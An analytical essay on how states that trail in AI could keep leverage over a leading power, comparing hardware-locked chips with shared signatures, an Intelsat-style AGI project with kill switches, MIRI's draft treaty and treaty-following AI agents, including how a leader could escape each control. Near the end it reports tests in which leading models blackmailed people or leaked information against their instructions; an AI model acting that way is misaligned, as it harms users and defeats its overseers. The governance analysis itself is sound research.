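Governments have more say over the versions of AI models that their own citizens use. Through OpenAI for Countries, which began in May 2025, OpenAI offers governments a ChatGPT adapted to local languages and needs. A ministry of education could ask for a model that follows the national curriculum. This helps the country but doesn't change which models OpenAI trains or how the American government uses them.

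Britain has found a better route to influence through its AI Security Institute, which tests American models before release. In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both described security flaws that the institute had found and they had then fixed. Britain has no vote at either company, but it has influence because its testers know things the companies want to know and because the companies let them in. Few other states that trail in AI could copy this, since it takes scarce experts and a lot of money. Britain first committed £100 million over two years, which Chatham House notes is less than major private laboratories spend in a week.

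### Influence as an intermediary

Some smaller states might gain influence by acting as brokers between the two powers. Tran (2026) argues this in *Brokerage in the Black Box* for South Korea, Singapore and India, which have technical skill and good relations with more than one side.

Tran writes that even someone with full access to a model's weights may be unable to explain why it produced a given answer, and that governments and companies have reasons to keep their systems secret. Regulators therefore rely more on audits, certificates and company testing records than on explanations of the model itself, which gives some authority to whoever runs the audits. Since the United States and China can't credibly check each other's capabilities or promises, Tran argues, a trusted third state could certify them or translate between their rules. Such a state could also delay taking sides, or side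 with each power on different issues, to keep both interested in its cooperation.

Singapore has acted as an intermediary in a small way. In 2025 it brought together researchers from several countries, including China and the United States, to agree on priorities for AI safety research. But certifying that a country has kept a promise not to train a dangerous model would require much more access than hosting a meeting, and China is reluctant to open its laboratories to outsiders, probably including Singaporean inspectors. China and the United States can also talk without an intermediary when they want to, as they did in the dialogue of September 2026.

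A widening American lead would weaken the intermediary further. Suppose Chinese restraint is worth 10 to the United States while China is close behind, and an intermediary raises the chance of a working agreement from 20 to 60 per cent. Its help is then worth 0.4 × 10 = 4 to the United States, which gives the United States a reason to listen to it. If China falls so far behind that its restraint is worth only 2, the same help is worth 0.8. If American systems can also detect most Chinese violations, so that an agreement would have a 55 per cent chance of working without the intermediary, its help raises that chance by only 5 percentage points and is worth 0.05 × 2 = 0.1. The United States would therefore have less reason to admit independent checks on itself, even though China would want them more than ever.

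The decline would be slower for some dangers. A Chinese model two years behind the best could still help a terrorist design a pathogen, so an intermediary that helped keep such models secure would remain useful to the United States. It would then influence what weaker developers do, but might have very little influence over the leader's own training runs.

Smaller states also gain when the two powers compete for their support. The European Union joined Pax Silica, an American-led group that aims to secure the supply chains AI depends on. China has since invited the EU to join WAICO, according to Зеркало.az, an Azerbaijani news site that cites a report from Brussels. Wiaterek and Snoeij suggest in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (2025) that India, OpenAI's second-largest market, could use that position to demand better terms. This leverage depends on India having another supplier. A Chinese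 model seven months behind American ones is good enough for most schools and offices, so India could plausibly switch. Chinese models would be a poor substitute if American models were years ahead and India's competitors were using them.

South Korea would keep its influence for longer because its companies make most of the specialised memory in advanced AI chips. The leading AI state needs that memory, so South Korea would have this influence even if it never acted as a mediator.

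### What the present bodies can tell us about entrenched seats

The events of 2025 and 2026 fit the realist account fairly well. States that trail in AI hold seats in broad bodies with little power, while the two strongest states discuss military AI between themselves and the American government settles AI companies' safeguards with the companies themselves. Mearsheimer would expect powerful states to build institutions this way.

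But this isn't evidence that a leader would ignore an entrenched seat, because no leader in AI has granted one. When the United States disregards the Global Dialogue, it breaks no rule and takes nothing from anyone. Supporting the realist claim about bypass would take a case in which followers cast a binding vote against the leader on something important and the leader didn't change what it did. The standards committees hold binding ballots on their own documents, but nobody has to follow those documents.

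Institutionalists can also point out that the bargain Ikenberry describes hasn't taken place. The United States hasn't asked India or Brazil to close a frontier laboratory, so it has had no such concession to trade a seat for. If it asked, and they refused to close one unless they got a veto, its response would be better evidence than its current speeches.

The American vote against the UN panel is harder to interpret. If formal voice were worthless, the United States would have had little reason to oppose a panel of 40 experts who can only write reports. It may have feared that their findings would encourage other governments to regulate American companies, in which case even weak bodies have some effective voice. But voting no had almost no downside, so the vote may have meant very little.

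States that trail in AI have their strongest legal power over American developers through their own laws. The European Union's AI Act applies to companies that offer models in the EU, wherever they are based, and allows fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover on developers of general-purpose models. Chatham House finds that few countries outside Europe have followed the EU's example, and that fear of an American backlash has helped push the EU towards a softer approach. The Act also wouldn't cover a model that an American company trained for its own government and never sold abroad.

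## Designs meant to keep a seat effective

A leader may later be able to ignore both the votes and the market rules that a follower relies on. Several researchers have proposed giving other states control over something the leader needs, such as an electronic signature that its AI chips require to keep working. A leader obeys an unwelcome decision only if a breach would hurt it more than it gained, so a good test of each design is what the follower could still withhold after the leader has pulled far ahead.

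### Chips that need other states' signatures

One proposal would build other states' consent into the hardware. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a sealed enclosure that would hold each AI chip and a second processor that checks everything going in and out of the chip. If anyone tampered with the enclosure, the device would erase its secret keys and could burn out tiny fuses to disable the chip permanently. The second processor could confirm that a training run had stayed under a cap without revealing anything else about the model. It could also enforce the cap by stopping the run.

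Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, explain how several states could share control over those rules.

1. During assembly, the factory stores the public keys of certain states or groups of states, called approvers. With these keys the device can check whether a signature really comes from an approver.
2. A new version of the rules takes effect only if every approver has signed it.
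3. Each version expires, after three months in their example. If the chip's owner hasn't installed a valid version by then, the chip stops working.
4. If the approvers can't agree on a new version, a majority of them can extend the current one.

Suppose the approvers are the United States, China, the European Union and a group of smaller states that share one key. The current rules cap training runs. In February the United States asks for a cap ten times higher, and the smaller states block it by refusing to sign. In March the other three extend the current rules, so every chip keeps running under the old cap.

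With locked chips, the leader can't start the forbidden run, however much it would gain, until it breaks the lock or obtains other chips.

But the veto protects whatever rules are already in force. If the first version has no cap on training, the United States can block a later cap by refusing to sign it. Aarne and Petrie point out that when every approver must agree, the one most willing to take risks in effect decides how much risk everyone runs. So the first version probably matters more to a follower than the right to vote on later ones.

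It also matters how many approvers must sign to extend old rules. If one signature were enough, the leader could sign a stricter version in public, secretly extend the looser one and keep using it in some of its data centres. If every approver had to sign, any one of them could shut down the world's locked AI chips by refusing to sign for three months. Requiring a majority avoids both problems, though with only three approvers, any two could still threaten to let the rules expire unless the third gave in.

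Aarne and Petrie also consider accepting the stronger veto for chips used in AI research. Chips that only run finished models could fall back on a permanent set of basic rules and keep working. This would make a follower's threat more believable, because the follower could stop the leader's research without switching off the models in its own hospitals.

Few followers would hold their own key. Aarne and Petrie expect the approvers to be major powers or blocs, and suggest that smaller states act together as one approver. If 60 states shared a key and decided by majority, no single state could block anything, and the leader would have to win over only 31 of them. The leader could concentrate aid or access to its models on the states most likely to agree. Giving each state a separate vote would make small states more independent, but major powers would probably reject a system in which the others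 could outvote them.

### Ways out of the lock

The leader could make chips without the lock. This would currently be slow, because no country can make frontier AI chips entirely at home. Aarne and Petrie suggest that states could deliberately keep the supply chain spread out. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, took more than four years to go from announcing its first factory in Arizona to mass production, and it still needed Dutch machines. Data centres can be built much faster. According to Finke, the fastest so far took about four months, and the fastest planned gigawatt-scale one should take 12 months.

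A slow exit gives other states time to react, but that helps only if they can punish the leader. Chips made before the agreement begins are a more immediate problem because they have no lock. Unless the agreement required states to register or retire them, the leader could use them for training from the first day.

The leader could also try to slip compromised devices into production. Aarne and Petrie propose thoroughly testing a random sample, perhaps one finished device in a thousand. If 1,000 devices were compromised, the sample would have a 63 per cent chance of including at least one of them. With 10,000, the chance would be above 99.99 per cent. Frontier training takes many thousands of chips, so the leader would struggle to hide enough compromised devices this way.

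A flaw in the design itself would be more dangerous. If the leader found one that unlocked all its chips at once, other states' chips would stay locked, and the leader could use its veto to block a repair. The leader is also the most likely to find such a flaw, because it has the best models for searching code. Aarne and Petrie think that even the possibility of falling so far behind could make locked chips unacceptable to many important states.

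Petrie and colleagues suggest that two rival blocs could each supply a security processor for the device, which would shut down if the two processors gave different results. This would give some protection against flaws planted by one side, but not against an honest mistake in the shared specification. States outside both blocs could trust the device as long as the blocs didn't collude. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of the technology can work, but they list several unsolved technical problems and expect early versions to be less secure.

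### When two rivals would keep the agreement

Since a determined state might break the lock, Aarne and Petrie ask whether it would want to. Their model has two equal blocs, and each values the agreement at 1. If one bloc secretly breaks it, the other eventually finds out and both race to build powerful AI. With probability d, the race ends in a catastrophe for both. Otherwise the bloc that broke the agreement wins with probability p, and winning is worth W. Losing the race and suffering a catastrophe are both worth 0. Neither bloc gains by breaking the agreement if

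W(1 − d)p < 1

Aarne and Petrie assume that W is at most 1.5 and d is at least 10 per cent, so the agreement holds as long as p is below 1/(1.5 × 0.9), or about 74 per cent. The summary in their main text gives W as "at least 1.5", but only the "at most" in their appendix supports the conclusion, because breaking the agreement becomes more tempting as the value of winning rises.

The table shows how high the chance of winning could be before a bloc would break the agreement.

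| Value of winning (W) | 5% risk of catastrophe | 10% risk | 33% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 70% | 74% | 100% |
| 2 | 53% | 56% | 75% |
| 3 | 35% | 37% | 50% |

If winning is worth 3 and the risk is 10 per cent, the agreement fails even when moving first brings no advantage, because an even chance of winning already exceeds the limit.

The assumption about W is therefore crucial, but it is little more than a guess. Aarne and Petrie estimate that W is between 2 and 10 for a state that values extra resources in proportion to their size, and near 1 for a state content with what it has. They choose a figure between these estimates, but neither estimate covers a government that wants to win mainly for its own safety.

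The 10 per cent risk has somewhat better support. Aarne and Petrie cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, in which the median respondent put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 5 per cent or more. They argue that the risk would be higher in an uncontrolled race, which could also lead to a great-power war. Stability, though, depends on how large the two governments believe the risk is.

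Treating defeat as equal to catastrophe also makes the agreement look more stable than it is, as Aarne and Petrie acknowledge, because most governments would rather lose to a rival than suffer a catastrophe. If defeat were worth 0.3 instead of 0, the limit on p would fall from 74 to about 68 per cent.

The model fits less well when the two states have unequal chances of winning. Aarne and Petrie write that a state with an 80 per cent chance of winning might still join. With W at 1.5, it would join only if it estimated the risk of catastrophe at more than about 17 per cent. They add that the weaker side could offer concessions to make the agreement more attractive. They concede that a state almost certain to win could give up part of its lead to proceed more carefully, which would lower d and make breaking the agreement more attractive.

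In the model, each bloc's ability to race deters the other from breaking the agreement. A follower that has closed its laboratory can't race, so it is in a much weaker position than either bloc. If this raises the leader's chance of winning to 98 per cent and lowers the risk of catastrophe to 5 per cent, breaking the agreement is worth 1.5 × 0.95 × 0.98 = 1.40 to the leader, well above the 1 it gets from complying.

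Aarne and Petrie conclude that an agreement based only on verification would probably be more stable than one based on locks, because each bloc could respond to a breach without first having to unlock its own chips. But a follower with no programme to restart gains little from being able to respond sooner, and would probably do better with even an imperfect lock on the leader's chips.

### Intelsat for AGI

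The leader and its allies could build AGI together instead of locking every state's chips. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), William MacAskill proposes an organisation modelled on the satellite body Intelsat. He calls the proposal a work in progress and expects many of its details to be wrong.

The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would stop training frontier models outside the project unless it gave permission. Countries would vote in proportion to their ownership shares. The United States would own 52 per cent, and the other eight founders would own 15 per cent between them, or less than 2 per cent each on average. Another 10 per cent would go to countries in good standing, including those outside the project that agreed not to train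 frontier models. Other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23 per cent, but companies would have no vote.

Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions include which company develops the AI, what limits to place on its values, when to deploy a model and whether to release its weights. These would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. Starting a training run isn't on the list, but it would have to follow a safety policy passed with two thirds of the votes.

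The requirement that two thirds of the founders agree to a major decision protects the other founders more than their 15 per cent of the shares does. If companies bought all the shares on sale, only 77 per cent of the shares could carry votes. The American 52 per cent would then be 67.5 per cent of the voting shares, enough for the United States to reach two thirds alone. If the 10 per cent for countries in good standing carried no votes either, the American share would be about 78 per cent. But any four of the nine founders could still block a major decision, because it would need the support of six. MacAskill's draft treaty text leaves out the requirement for two thirds of the founders, so a follower should insist on restoring it.

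Members with a minority vote could protect an important limit on the AI's values if they used that vote early. MacAskill suggests that such limits should prevent the AI from being loyal to any single country or person. Once a model had this limit, the United States couldn't remove it just by outvoting the others, at least with the founders' requirement in place. The United States could still try to take control of the project and retrain the model.

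MacAskill proposes three physical safeguards against this. Half of the project's computing capacity would be outside the United States. The leaders of all founding members would have access to kill switches for the data centres. The project would also encrypt each model's weights and divide them among the founders, so that nobody could decrypt them unless six of the nine agreed.

These designs would give states that trail in AI something to withhold, but each has a weakness. The project has to decrypt a model to run it, at least inside its chips, and whoever controls those chips might copy the weights unless the hardware prevented it. A government could also seize data centres on its own territory and disconnect the switches before anyone used them.

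Half of the project's computing capacity could still be a lot. MacAskill wants training runs three to ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. If the project's computing capacity grew proportionally, the American half would be 1.5 to five times what American developers would have had without the project. Other members would have helped build it and stopped their own frontier training.

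The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany could also stop selling chip parts and machines after an American seizure. That leverage might matter more than their votes, but they already have it, and the project could weaken it if they supplied several years' equipment in advance.

The timing of the final treaty would also favour the United States. The draft is an interim arrangement that members would replace within five years of developing AGI, or by 2045 if that came first. They might therefore renegotiate their rights just after the shift in power, when the other founders would be easiest to ignore. To avoid this, the other founders could require that the interim rights continue until every founder accepts a replacement.

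Countries outside the project would get money, access to some models and a promise that members wouldn't use AI to violate their sovereignty. These countries would not hold a switch or any part of a model. Members could decide by a major vote that a country was no longer in good standing, and it would lose these benefits and be unable to trade in AI products with members.

### A council of two

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence. Its draft treaty, set out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), gives formal power mainly to the two states that could otherwise build superintelligence. The treaty's executive council begins with the United States and China and decides by consensus. Either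 member can veto the technical body's decisions. The council can invite other states to join its debate.

The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations, slightly less than DeepSeek used for a leading model in 2024. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and either side can refuse. Any party can ask for an inspection of a suspicious site, but the council has to approve the request by consensus. Japan could therefore request an inspection of an American data centre, but the United States could block it.

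Scher and colleagues propose this arrangement so that decision-making power reflects existing power, and they expect states to negotiate further council seats according to their bargaining advantages. Keeping the council small also makes the rules easier to change quickly. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) likewise reports that some proposals favour treaties between two states because these may be easier to achieve in the short term.

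A seat that depends on a state's power does little to protect a state that is losing power. South Korea might negotiate a seat today because of its memory chips, but it would have nothing similar to offer if the leading AI state learned to make them. China is better placed because it would be a member from the start, with a veto and its own inspectors.

The draft protects states that trail in AI mainly by slowing the shift in power, through the cap and a ban on some AI research. A small state without a seat could then be safer than one with a vote in a body that let the race continue. But the small state would depend on the United States and China to keep the halt in place, and couldn't stop them from lifting it together.

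The leader could break the cap quickly because the draft lets states keep their AI chips to run existing models. A data centre with 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, working at half their maximum speed, would reach 10²⁴ operations in under six hours. A run of 10²⁷ operations would take it about eight months, though a larger data centre would finish sooner. Monitoring should reveal the breach long before such a run ends, giving China time to resume its own training, impose sanctions or try to sabotage the run.

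Scher and colleagues acknowledge that keeping the chips may leave too little time to stop a breach. They estimate that if states instead dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. Their draft keeps the chips so that people can go on using existing AI. The draft already asks the United States to give up its technological lead, and requiring states to dismantle the chips would make it even harder to accept.

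### AI systems that follow treaties

A treaty could also take effect through the AI systems that a government uses. In *Treaty-Following AI*, Maas and Olasunkanmi (2025) propose that states use AI agents that obey orders unless an order would violate a chosen treaty. An agent is an AI system that can pursue a difficult goal without step-by-step instructions. The idea extends law-following AI, which the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) credits to O'Keefe and colleagues.

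Before acting, the agent would check its instructions against the treaty. Suppose the treaty allows a higher training cap only if 70 of 100 votes support it. An official tells an agent to prepare a run above the current cap, but the agent finds that the latest proposal to raise the cap received only 64 votes, so it refuses. The followers' votes would then affect what happened inside the leader's government, even if other states could no longer punish a breach.

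This could help replace the restraint human officials now provide by refusing or exposing illegal orders. Maas and Olasunkanmi cite experiments in which ordinary AI agents complied with requests to cheat much more often than people did.

They also recognise the commitment problem that followers face, and suggest that treaty-following agents could make promises to share benefits "nearly irrevocable". That seems too optimistic if the leader controls the agents' training. A government that wanted to break the treaty could retrain them or switch to other models, perhaps within days or weeks. It might take longer if the agents ran much of the state and officials couldn't safely replace them all at once.

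*Mind The Gap* (2026) raises the technical objection that the proposal assumes an AI can reflect on legal questions and decide to refuse an illegal action. An agent might write a sensible legal analysis and then not follow it. Maas and Olasunkanmi themselves describe tests in which leading models blackmailed people or leaked information, often when their instructions forbade it. Even a reliable agent would have to interpret vague treaty language, and the leader might train it to do so generously.

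The proposal also covers only agents that states use, so an agent in a ministry could refuse to help with a forbidden run while a company carried it out with its own staff. Followers would need the treaty to cover developers' agents too.

Some of the legal uncertainty is easier to reduce. Finke quotes the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, under which a state can't normally leave a treaty that has no exit clause unless the parties meant to allow it or the treaty's nature implies it. A state can also invoke a fundamental change of circumstances to leave, but only if the parties didn't foresee the change and it meets other strict conditions. A follower could therefore ask for a preamble stating that the parties expect AI to alter the balance of power. An agent applying the treaty would then have good grounds to reject the leader's claim that its new strength had released it from the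 treaty. But if the treaty has an ordinary exit clause, the agent would still let the leader leave after giving notice.

### What a follower could still withhold

The table compares the four designs after a shift in power. The times are rough estimates based on present technology.

| Design | What the follower holds | How the leader could escape | How long that might take | Followers covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
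| Locked chips | A signature needed for new rules | Make unlocked chips, or find a flaw in the lock | Several years for new chips, perhaps days after finding a flaw | Major powers or blocs, with one shared key for smaller states |
| Intelsat for AGI | Votes on major decisions, kill switches, parts of model weights and foreign data centres | Seize the American data centres and copy the weights | Days or weeks, or four to 12 months to replace a lost data centre | The eight other founders |
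| MIRI council | A veto and the right to refuse approval for training | Start a banned run on existing chips | Hours to break the cap, probably months to train a much stronger model | China, and other states that negotiate a seat |
| Treaty-following AI | Nothing, unless it can block changes to the agents | Retrain or replace the agents | Perhaps days or weeks | Any party to the treaty |

Of these designs, locked chips would take the leader longest to get around, as long as the lock has no serious flaw. They could also strengthen treaty-following AI. If the chips ran only approved agents, and every approver had to sign off on changes to those agents, the leader couldn't quietly retrain them without first breaking the lock or building other chips. But the arrangement would then depend on one piece of security hardware, and advanced AI might shorten the time needed to defeat that hardware and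 to build a domestic chip industry.

A state with no key, no place on the council and no essential factory would have little to withhold under any of these designs. It might still benefit from locked chips without a vote. Petrie and colleagues describe how a leading state could place a model on a follower's chips for the follower's private use. The follower couldn't copy the model or remove its safeguards, and the leader couldn't take it back. The model would gradually become outdated, but the follower would still have it after power shifted.

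The three-month expiry could undo this protection. A leader that had secretly freed its own chips could persuade enough approvers not to extend the rules, and the follower's chips would stop working. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the devices could permanently allow certain uses, including running models known to be safe, once particular authorities had approved them. A follower that accepted a model as part of its payment would need that permission in its chips from the start, because adding it later would require the leader's signature.
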